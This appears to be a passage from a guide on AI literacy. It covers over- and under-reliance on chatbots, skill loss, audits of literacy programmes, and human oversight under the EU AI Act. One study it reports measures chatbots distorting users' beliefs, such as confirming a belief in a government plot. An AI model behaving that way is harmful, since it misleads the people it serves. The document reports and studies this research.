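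The editor should pass the question to a colleague if good sources conflict, if judging them takes expertise the editor lacks, or if a remaining error would do serious harm. The colleague needs the exact claim, the sources already checked and the reason for doubt. The editor should hold back the chatbot's argument until the colleague has formed a view, for the same reason that the editor answered first. If nobody can settle the question in time, the editor can leave the entry blank.

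### Changing the system instead

Designers can build some of this routine into the software so people don't have to remember it. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), people gave an initial answer to each question, saw an AI's advice, made a final choice and then learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the system added an explanation supporting its advice on the next question, and if it was above 8, the system added a reason why that advice might be wrong.

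In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group, over-reliance when trust was high was 56.4% without this help and 42.4% with it. Under-reliance when trust was low was 65.1% without it and 44.4% with it. Answering first and getting feedback after every question isn't enough for everyone. People in the group without the help did both, yet when their trust was high they still switched to wrong advice more than half the time.

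Pupils at the French workshop accepted fewer poor prompts, but also slightly fewer good ones. The adaptive system reduced both kinds of mistake. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the system had the advantage of responding to each person's trust at the time, which a lesson can't do.

The counter-arguments may have worked partly because they revealed the model's uncertainty. The model produced ten lines of reasoning for each question, and the system could show a counter-argument only if at least one line reached the other answer. People were therefore more likely to see a counter-argument when the model was unsure. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found in an exploratory analysis that people who saw AI arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the AI's guess was wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of a model's uncertainty, and one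 of them led people to search the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Without an uncertainty display, the difference was not significant.

In another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, even a ten-second pause before the final choice reduced over-reliance when people's trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people who trusted it too little, and the message was untrue because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

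A practical weakness of the adaptive system is that it requires a measure of how much people trust it. The researchers tried to infer this from what happened on earlier questions and did poorly, so a real product would have to keep asking users. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is right 99% of the time on a task, giving people a reason to doubt every answer may do more harm than good.

Srinivasan and Thomason did not test what happens when the help is removed. People might have learned to look for counter-arguments themselves, or they might have learned to rely on the system for warnings. In the second case, they would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer was safe, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did with their navigation system. Someone who then moved to a chatbot without warnings could be worse off than a person who had never had them.

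An employer could find out by randomly assigning staff to get the software prompts, learn the routine, or do both. After two months, the employer would switch off the prompts and compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. If the prompts-only group got worse and the others didn't, the routine would be worth the extra teaching time. Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to teach the routine even where the software already helps, because people will also use systems their employer didn't choose.

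## Keeping the ability to judge without the AI

Two editors can follow the same routine for checking a chatbot's answer and catch very different numbers of errors. An editor who spent years looking up broadcast dates by hand may remember that a station wasn't yet on air on the date the chatbot gives for its first programme, while one who has always had the chatbot may not think to look. People mostly learn such things by doing the work, much of which the chatbot now does for them.

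"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person, then leave a person to notice failures and take over. Taking over requires more skill than normal running because the plant is behaving strangely, but the operator is out of practice. More reliable automation makes this worse by giving the operator fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge also pointed out that operators at the time had learned the job by hand before the automation arrived, and that later ones would not have.

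### Trials with an unaided test

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026), each of the four sessions had a maths lesson, then practice problems, then an exam without notes or computers. During practice, one group had textbooks and notes, another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had "GPT Tutor", which gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor's users did about as well as the group without AI.

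Most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time, so they missed the practice and also copied mistakes. GPT Tutor avoided both problems because the researchers had told it to give hints and had given it the correct solutions. We can't tell from the trial which change mattered more. Current models also make far fewer mistakes in school maths.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey, 2026) reports the trials with 1,222 people mentioned earlier. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the right answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

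Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a situation closer to a job by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result. In the study, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

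| Trial | What people worked on | Unaided score after working with AI | Unaided score after working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 3 | Reading | 76% | 89% |
| Shen and Tamkin | A new code library | 50% | 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | A technical topic | 63% | 56% |
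| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | The same topic | 55% | 50% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, so the AI could have kept in weak participants who would have been dropped without it. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone used the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. Part of the gap may also reflect effort more than knowledge. In the first and third experiments, people who had lost the AI skipped significantly more questions, and nobody earned extra for a right answer.

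The programmers' scores come from Anthropic's summary of the experiment, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs when an AI has written it. The programmers who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show what either group would have known a month later. On average, using AI didn't save a significant amount of time.

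### Why AI helped in some trials

Much seems to depend on what people ask the AI to do. Of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's study, 49% used it mainly to support their own work, often by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% had it do the work. The second group wrote better essays while they had the AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Among the programmers, the four who had the AI do all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%.

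People chose how to use the AI, though, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of people in each group. In Liu and colleagues' data, participants who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Leaving the assistant unused can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

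The task matters too. In Contractor and Reyes's study, ChatGPT could write the essay but couldn't take the test, and students with AI used the time they saved on writing to read and search. Contractor and Reyes point out that students at home might have spent that time on something else. Each test also had only five questions. Students who had used AI broke the rules more often on the first test, which may account for up to a third of their immediate gain.

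Designers can build AI tutors that make pupils work out answers themselves. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The human tutors praised LearnLM's Socratic questions, which lead pupils towards an answer without stating it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) included coaches that withheld final answers, but also tools that revealed worked answers on request, so its overall result can't show that withholding answers caused the improvement. The safest conclusion for a course designer is that learners should produce an answer before they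 see one, though they can still ask for an explanation.

### Effects over months

Short trials can't show the effects of using AI every week. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of records for 26,811 pupils in a Chinese county. It compared how pupils' scores changed after they started using AI with the scores of pupils who never did. Homework scores rose by 18% and time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The exam losses were concentrated among the roughly four-fifths of AI users who finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI. AI users who still spent as long on homework as non-users lost little.

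Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so a loss of interest in school might have led some of them both to start using it and to do worse in exams. Their lower scores would then look like an effect of AI. The effect is also suspiciously large. It equals 1.4 standard deviations of the average monthly score, or about half that within a single subject, and even the smaller figure would be enormous for a change in homework habits. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because it agrees with the trials in which people could copy answers.

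Surveys are even weaker evidence. Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 students and found that trust in AI and routine use of it were associated with lower cognitive engagement, roughly the effort students put into thinking. A one-time survey can't show whether AI lowered engagement, students who already disliked effort turned to AI, or a dull course led students both to think less and to use AI more. To find out, researchers would have to assign AI use at random and measure what students can do unaided, as well as the effort they report.

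### What chat records can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of far more people than any trial. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, in which the AI might badly distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming their belief in a government plot against them, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential for any form of disempowerment was much more common in conversations about relationships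 and lifestyle, at about 8%.

These rates are rough. A Claude model did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates "moderate" from "severe". The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could miss someone who sends a message the AI wrote and regrets it the next day. They also had no comparison group to show what the same people would have believed or done without AI.

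The low rate of severe cases is also weak evidence about skill. Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that usage records are much better evidence of people applying skills they already have than of people forming new ones. A programmer may type the same request for a function whether or not they could have written it themselves. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 competitive programmers, therefore looks at contests that ban AI to help distinguish those who practise with AI from those who use it instead of practising.

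### The calculator argument

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. People who worry about lost skills often hear that calculators replaced arithmetic and did no harm. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, recount that 72% of respondents to a mid-1970s magazine survey opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders, but they find little evidence that calculators have since damaged pupils' arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

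But calculators differ from chatbots in ways that matter here. Kelly and Burkell note that a calculator does a small, routine part of a problem, and that pupils usually learn arithmetic before they may use one. A chatbot can do the whole assignment, including the parts that teach people to weigh evidence. Liu and colleagues add that even skills a machine can do may be needed to learn others, as fractions are for algebra. Kelly and Burkell find a closer comparison in satellite navigation, whose heavy users tend to know their surroundings less well. (That evidence has the same weakness as a survey, because people with a poor sense of direction also use it more.)

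A calculator hardly ever gets a calculation wrong, so its users mainly have to catch their own typing errors. They don't need long multiplication for this, but they do need to be able to estimate. Someone who means to multiply 48 by 25 but types 480 will get 12,000, and will notice the mistake only if they know the answer should be close to 50 times 25, which is 1,250.

The *Royal Majesty* shows the same for GPS. The ship also had Loran-C, which could have shown its officers that the GPS position was wrong. They needed to know that the two positions should agree and to keep comparing them, but they didn't need to navigate by the stars.

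### Which skills to keep

People can safely give up a skill if something else will catch mistakes in time and they don't need the skill to learn or use another one. By that test, an experienced editor can stop memorising station names, alphabetising lists and converting date formats, because a colleague or a simple program would catch most mistakes. Drafting summaries is harder to classify. It may be a chore for someone who has written hundreds, but a new editor may learn from it how to find the sentence that changes how the rest of a document should be read.

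To notice an error, editors need enough background to recognize an implausible answer and the ability to read a source closely. They don't have to know the right answer. Programmers likewise need to be able to find faults in code, even if they no longer remember the exact commands for writing it.

People have to know which distinctions matter before they can frame a question. For example, a series can appear on a local station before a national network picks it up. An editor who doesn't know this may ask who "showed" the series and get a true answer to the wrong question. Checking that answer won't reveal the mistake, because the sources will confirm it. Kelly and Burkell warn that students can also lose practice they need when they have AI generate ideas, which many schools regard as a responsible use.

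To refuse an AI's answer, a person needs a view of what the work is for and a way to continue without the AI. An editor who can't write an entry alone has to print what the chatbot offers or leave a gap. Refusing also takes persistence, which is why the skipped questions in Liu and colleagues' experiments matter.

### Deciding what to test, and how often

An employer or teacher can start by asking, for each task, what would happen if the AI gave a wrong answer or stopped working, and who would notice. Any skill that person would need goes on the list of skills to keep. The publisher's list might look like this.

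| Task | What the chatbot may do | What the editor must do unaided | First retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and stations | Suggest an answer | Spot an impossible date and find an independent source | After three months |
| Summaries | Write a draft | Find the main points and conditions in a document | After three months |
| New entries | Suggest topics and wording | Decide what readers need to know, and write a usable entry | After six months |
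| Claims about living people | Find possible sources | Recognise a claim that could lead to a lawsuit, and stop it | After one month |

Editors should take the first test before they start using the chatbot, or as soon as possible if they already use it. The test should resemble the job. For the first task, it could give editors 20 finished entries, some with errors, and access to the archives but no AI. The publisher shouldn't replace the test with editors' ratings of their own skill, since the Turkish pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as the others.

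Someone also has to supervise the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. In the trial described in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,047 Taipei high school students learned Python with a chatbot but took the final exam in person with no digital devices.

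No experiment has established how often to repeat such a test, so the intervals in the table are starting points. The publisher can adjust them by estimating the damage an unnoticed decline would do. Suppose an editor judges 40 doubtful answers a month and gets 90% of them right. If accuracy falls to 70%, the editor will make eight more mistakes a month. With a test every three months, a decline that began just after one test could cause 24 extra mistakes before the next. That may be tolerable for broadcast dates but not for accusations of fraud, which should have a second reader as well as a monthly test.

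A 20-item test can usually detect a fall of that size. If the publisher follows up whenever someone gets 15 or fewer right, it will catch about three in four editors who have dropped to 70%. An editor who is still at 90% will score that low about 4% of the time, so the publisher should respond to a low score with a second test before doing anything else. If scores hold up twice in a row, the publisher can double the interval between tests. If they fall, it should halve the interval and have the editor do some of the work without the chatbot each week.

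New editors need more than this, because they have no existing skill to maintain. They should do each kind of task by hand until they pass the test, using the chatbot only for explanations, before using it for the work itself. Experienced editors can start using it at once, but they need retests too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues that found signs of lost skill among endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they began using AI routinely.

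If an editor's score stays low even after more practice, the publisher should stop counting that editor's approval as a check on the chatbot.

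## Judging a public AI literacy programme

Parents and taxpayers can't test a whole school system the way a publisher can test editors it has trained, so they have to judge a public AI literacy programme from its documents, its lessons and whatever results the organisers publish. Most of the documents are voluntary guidance, and they differ in how far they treat refusing to use AI as part of literacy.

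### What governments are asking for

The main legal duty comes from Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which covers organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally. It originally required them to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and specified that organisations don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

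The new wording of Article 4 took effect on July 27, 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. National authorities were due to start enforcing the article a week later, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Even under the old wording, employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew, as Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ* notes. An employer who makes a genuine attempt to teach can therefore comply even if staff finish the course accepting whatever a chatbot produces, so compliance is weak evidence that they have learned anything. The duty also doesn't cover people who use AI only in their private lives.

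For schools, the OECD and the European Commission presented the AILit Framework on June 18, 2026. It lists 19 competences under four headings: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* calls it a "common reference" for schools to adapt, so no country has to adopt it. The framework may still gain influence through the law. The amended Article 4 directs an EU board to recommend common objectives for AI literacy, taking European competence frameworks into account, and the regulation's preamble lists this one as an example.

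The OECD also plans to test AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international survey of 15-year-olds. ACER, an Australian research organisation, will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the test, which also covers media literacy. Some tasks would be short multiple-choice questions. Others would give students a simulated desktop with a browser and AI tools, because what students say about an abstract situation may differ from what they would do in it. In the sample task, a student plays a journalist who researches a news item and reports whether it is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate.

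A task like this could measure reliance much better than a questionnaire. It could also detect students who reject accurate news, if enough of the items are accurate and the scorers report that error separately. The draft doesn't settle either point, and the OECD will revise it after trials.

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published two frameworks in 2024, one with 12 competencies for students and one with 15 for teachers. These are also guidance, as is the framework for workforce training and education that the US Department of Labor issued on February 13, 2026. THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026) reports that the department defines AI literacy as competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with a primary focus on generative AI. "Responsibly" might cover refusing to use AI, but the definition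 doesn't mention refusal. LexBlog's *New DOL Guidance Encourages Employer AI Literacy Training* (2026) notes that the department also recommends experiential learning, which could include practice with real errors.

States and districts mostly govern American schools. In their August Associated Press report, *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy*, Gecker and Bynum (2026) counted 37 states with official AI guidance for schools. Utah goes further than most, with a law requiring every district to have an AI policy by July 2027. Its AI education specialist led training for more than 7,000 teachers in a year, almost a third of the state's total. That attendance is impressive, but it doesn't measure what anyone learned.

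Estonia has gone further by giving pupils the tools. The government announced its AI Leap programme in February 2025 and planned to start that autumn with about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils, using OpenAI's education version of ChatGPT. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) argues that schools should teach pupils to monitor their own thinking before introducing AI. Otherwise, it warns, independent learners will benefit while others let AI think for them. A national average could hide this, because the independent learners' gains could cancel out the others' losses. Estonia would need to report results separately for pupils who started out weak, including results on tests without AI.

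### Five questions to ask

Anyone with access to a programme's lessons and tests can audit it with the five questions below.

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Does it teach when not to use AI? | An exercise in which leaving AI out is sometimes the right answer | Every exercise ends with a better prompt |
| Do learners meet errors and get feedback? | A set of real answers, right and wrong, with a key that learners see after deciding | The teacher shows one spectacular failure |
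| Does it test behaviour and both kinds of mistake? | How often learners accept wrong answers and reject right ones, before and after the course | Satisfaction scores or attendance figures |
| Can someone revise its message? | A date on each claim about what AI can do, and the name of whoever rechecks it | "AI can't do this", with no date |
| Who paid for it, and who wrote it? | The funding agreement, the authors' names and any right to veto content | A company's logo but no author |

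The third question matters most. If learners accept fewer wrong AI answers after a course without rejecting more right ones, and still do so months later, the course has worked, even if a chatbot company wrote it. Good answers to the other four questions suggest only that a course is likely to work.

An auditor should ask for an example to support every "yes", because a programme can list critical thinking among its aims without ever giving learners a wrong answer to find. If the organisers haven't published something, the auditor should record it as unknown and ask them about it, because a small school district may have a good test and no reason to put it online.

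### Two audits

The table applies the questions to an international framework and to a course that the Charleston County school district in South Carolina is giving its students.

| | AILit Framework | Charleston's student course |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outcome | Learners "justify decisions to accept, revise or reject" AI outputs | "Always verify any factual information you get from GenAI" |
| When not to use AI | Yes, as a separate competence | Partly, through advice about personal data |
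| Errors with feedback | Partly, in a few checking exercises | Partly, in scenarios with invented studies |
| Behaviour and both mistakes | No test supplied | Unknown |
| Revisable message | The skills yes, some of the facts no | Yes for the main advice |
| Who paid and wrote | Two public bodies, with help from a nonprofit | The district, with help from a training organisation; funding unknown |

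The framework's strongest feature is its treatment of refusal. One of its competences is deciding whether to use AI at all for a given task. In the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, Rowe (2026) writes that refusing AI "can be a responsible and informed choice". In one suggested exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to corners of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choices and change corners if someone convinces them.

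This exercise gets pupils thinking about the choice, but the most persuasive child may win the argument with a wrong answer. Another exercise fixes that problem by having teams first decide which steps to give the AI, then make the same product with and without it and compare the results. A teacher could use the first exercise to collect predictions and the second to test some of them.

The exercises on checking are sensible but few. Pupils compare an AI's solution to a maths problem with the method their teacher taught, or look up restaurants an AI recommended to see whether the information is out of date. They learn whether the AI was right in each case, but a handful of cases can't show them how often it is right or what its errors have in common, so a teacher would need to add many more.

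In a lesson on self-driving cars, pupils watch videos and discuss when human judgement should override the software. The lesson also needs to teach them how often the car and human drivers make mistakes in such situations. Otherwise, they are likely to conclude that overriding is always the safe choice.

The framework's stated outcome treats accepting an AI answer as no less valid than rejecting it, which makes it better than most warnings about AI. But it asks learners to *justify* their decisions, and a fluent pupil can justify a wrong one. A school could turn the outcome into a test by giving pupils 20 AI answers, 14 of them right, and counting how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject, with their reasons marked separately. The OECD and the Commission can fairly reply that they wrote a framework, not an exam. Testing is then the school's responsibility, and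 a school that says it follows the framework hasn't yet shown that its pupils judge AI any better.

Some of the framework's claims about AI may become outdated. It teaches pupils that AI "lacks emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them. Philosophers dispute parts of this, and a pupil who had learned that AI lacks originality would not have expected a model to solve open problems in mathematics. The sources cited for the claim date from 2016 to 2023. The skills should stay useful for longer, especially evaluating a system against set criteria, which pupils can repeat with every new version. A teacher could turn the doubtful claims into questions and have pupils look for evidence on both sides.

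The two public bodies produced the framework with support from CodeAI, formerly Code.org, an American nonprofit whose donors have long included Microsoft, Google and Amazon. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. Rostan says in *Your AILit Framework is Here!* that the Commission co-funded the work and that CodeAI managed the research and drafting. Rostan used AI agents to prepare that article, so an auditor should confirm both points with the Commission. The framework's lessons cover AI's energy use, biased data and features designed to keep people using chatbots, so it would be unfair to call it industry propaganda on this evidence.

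Charleston's course, with its scenario about invented studies in a research paper, has a narrower aim. Its advice to "always verify" will still apply after most changes of model, but it is impossible to follow literally. Checking a paper with 40 facts would take two hours at three minutes each, and a student who can't check everything may give up on checking. The course says that verifying matters most for classwork, but students also need to know which facts to check first, such as those the paper's argument depends on.

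The advice also leaves out what to do after checking. Two students might both check an answer, and one might then reject it just because the first search result contradicted it. A test that recorded only whether they had opened a source would give them the same mark.

Gecker and Bynum mention a warning not to share personal information with chatbots, but no lesson on refusing to use them. The district wrote its AI policy with input from teachers, students and parents, and learned from focus groups that students were using AI everywhere without guidance. It had help from AI for Education, an organisation that drafts policies and trains staff for schools. The organisation's instructor gave the demonstration with the misspelt map. AI for Education benefits when schools decide they need AI training, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour one chatbot over another.

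The district could fill most of the gaps with little extra work. It already has the research-paper scenario, so a teacher could add five genuine studies to the invented ones and ask students which they would cite. The district could then identify students who rejected the genuine studies as well as those who believed the invented ones.

### Courses from AI companies

AI companies supply much of the teaching about AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer schools training in their own tools. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a $23 million training academy with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the academy would help teachers use AI and let them tell companies how to make AI serve children better.

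AI companies that offer literacy courses may well be sincere, but they also stand to gain customers. Teachers who learn on one company's chatbot will probably keep using it, and their pupils may do the same. The conflict of interest is sharpest when a course covers under-reliance and over-reliance. A company loses money when people reject good answers and stop using its product, but when people accept bad answers, most of the harm falls on them unless the results are serious enough to cause a scandal. An auditor should therefore expect a company's course to deal better with under-reliance than with over-reliance, and should look hardest at how it treats errors.

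Only the companies know when a model has changed and which tasks it does badly in their own tests, and they can supply hundreds of real errors for practice. Only Anthropic, for instance, could trace the complaints about Claude Code to their causes. Companies also sometimes publish unwelcome results. Anthropic publicised the experiment in which programmers who used an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz about what they had just worked on.

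Microsoft's *Use the AI Literacy Framework to clarify decisions*, a training module for schools, advises coaches to have staff name the decision they face before they select a tool. It also tells administrators to state who is accountable and what safeguards apply "before any adoption moves forward". This is good advice, and a school that followed it might decide to buy nothing. An auditor would want to check whether any of the module's examples end with that decision.

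Conflicts of interest can also arise without money from AI companies. A local healthcare provider, which has little to gain from chatbot sales, gave $500,000 for a team to run more than 150 AI literacy sessions around Utah. But the state's AI specialist both trains teachers and negotiates discounts on AI tools for schools. Someone who has arranged a purchase may find it awkward to teach that the product is often unnecessary.

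A reasonable arrangement is for the company to pay and to supply access and examples of errors, while a university team chooses the test questions and may publish the results without the company's permission. If the programme can't reach every school at once, a lottery can decide which schools go first. The team then tests pupils at those schools and at the schools still waiting on the same day. This costs little more than testing only the pupils who took the course, and it shows what would have happened without the course.

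Independent researchers have already evaluated a company's lesson this way. In 2017 Facebook showed its users a short list of tips for spotting false news. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested the tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. Among Americans, reading the tips widened the gap between the perceived accuracy of mainstream and false headlines by 26.5%, and some of the improvement lasted several weeks. The gap grew by 17.5% among highly educated Indians online, but the tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

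### When a course produces cynics

People who read Facebook's tips rated false headlines as less accurate, but they also rated mainstream headlines as slightly less accurate. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, where fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in both false and true claims.

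Most of what people read is true, so making them more suspicious can do more harm than good. The publisher's course, for example, made learners more suspicious but hardly better at telling true claims from false ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a popular kind of media literacy training has this fault. In the online game *Bad News*, players spread misinformation to learn the tricks, an approach that psychologists call inoculation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used signal detection theory to reanalyse five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game. They found that players became more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from false. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled more than 30 experiments on inoculation and found that it improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. One author of this analysis had helped develop the games,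 which is a reason to read it carefully but not to dismiss it.

The choice of test items may explain part of the disagreement. If the false items use the tricks from the game, such as emotional language, and the true items are bland, players can score well by rejecting anything emotional. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement when the true and false items were comparable. An AI course could have the same problem. If learners practise on wrong answers without links and right answers with links, they may learn to judge by the link alone, so a fair test also needs right answers without links and wrong answers with them.

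The same question applies to PISA. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want students to approach digital content with "a healthy dose of skepticism", and they cite inoculation as a promising method. (Their expert group includes Jon Roozenbeek, another developer of *Bad News*.) One proposed task does let students answer that it is safe to accept the information they see. If that is seldom the right answer, countries could raise their scores by teaching suspicion.

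Slogans can also make people cynical. An official at Utah's Board of Education suggested telling young children, "People can lie. A program can lie. A robot can lie." Each sentence is fair, but together they give a child no reason to believe a teacher more than a chatbot, or a good chatbot more than a bad one. The class could then check which sources are usually right about a subject such as dinosaurs.

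An auditor can check for cynicism by adding a few questions unrelated to AI. Before and after the course, learners rate a mix of accurate statements from an encyclopaedia or a public health agency and false ones from unreliable websites. If their trust in the accurate statements falls, they have become suspicious of more than chatbots. The organisers should then include more correct answers in the exercises and tell learners how often each source is correct.

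## What human oversight requires of overseers and the public

A course can make people better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but this skill protects nobody unless people can act on it. The editor in the earlier examples could always leave an entry blank, but a loan officer who reviews a bank's automated credit decisions may have 100 to get through in a day and a manager who dislikes delays. The loan applicants can't see the system at all.

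The officer is an overseer, someone an organisation has assigned to supervise a system. The applicants are members of the public, who use AI systems, are affected by their decisions and vote on the rules for them. Overseers have to judge the system itself, but most of the public can't, so they have to judge the people who check it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems classed as high-risk, including many that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with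 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of this provision. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history doesn't explain why. They also find that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. For example, the provider controls the screen the loan officer looks at, but the bank sets the workload.

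Awareness is a weak remedy. In the spacecraft experiment, most students who had received only a warning still missed the aid's first silent failure.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer errors through. If each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, two working independently will both confirm only 16%, but the figure stays at 40% if the second just follows the first. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

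None of this applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the bank's main duty to its officers under the Act is the weaker one of supporting their AI literacy.

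### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Overseers first need causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does a loan officer whose overrides head office ignores. Second, they need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that a risk is imminent and what would reduce it. Third, they need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of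 a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that almost anyone's mind would wander. Finally, overseers need fitting intentions, which means they have to want to reduce the risk.

A course can supply much of the knowledge and some of the attention, but only the bank can give its officers authority and time. Pay matters too, because an officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan could have every ability listed in Article 14 and still have a reason to let bad loans through. Article 14 provides for overriding and stopping a system, but it doesn't mention the overseer's intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work motivating and satisfying may encourage better intentions, although designers can't rule out conflicts of interest.

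Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions, so a well-meaning overseer who can't be effective isn't morally responsible for the harm, even if their position in the organisation suggests they are.

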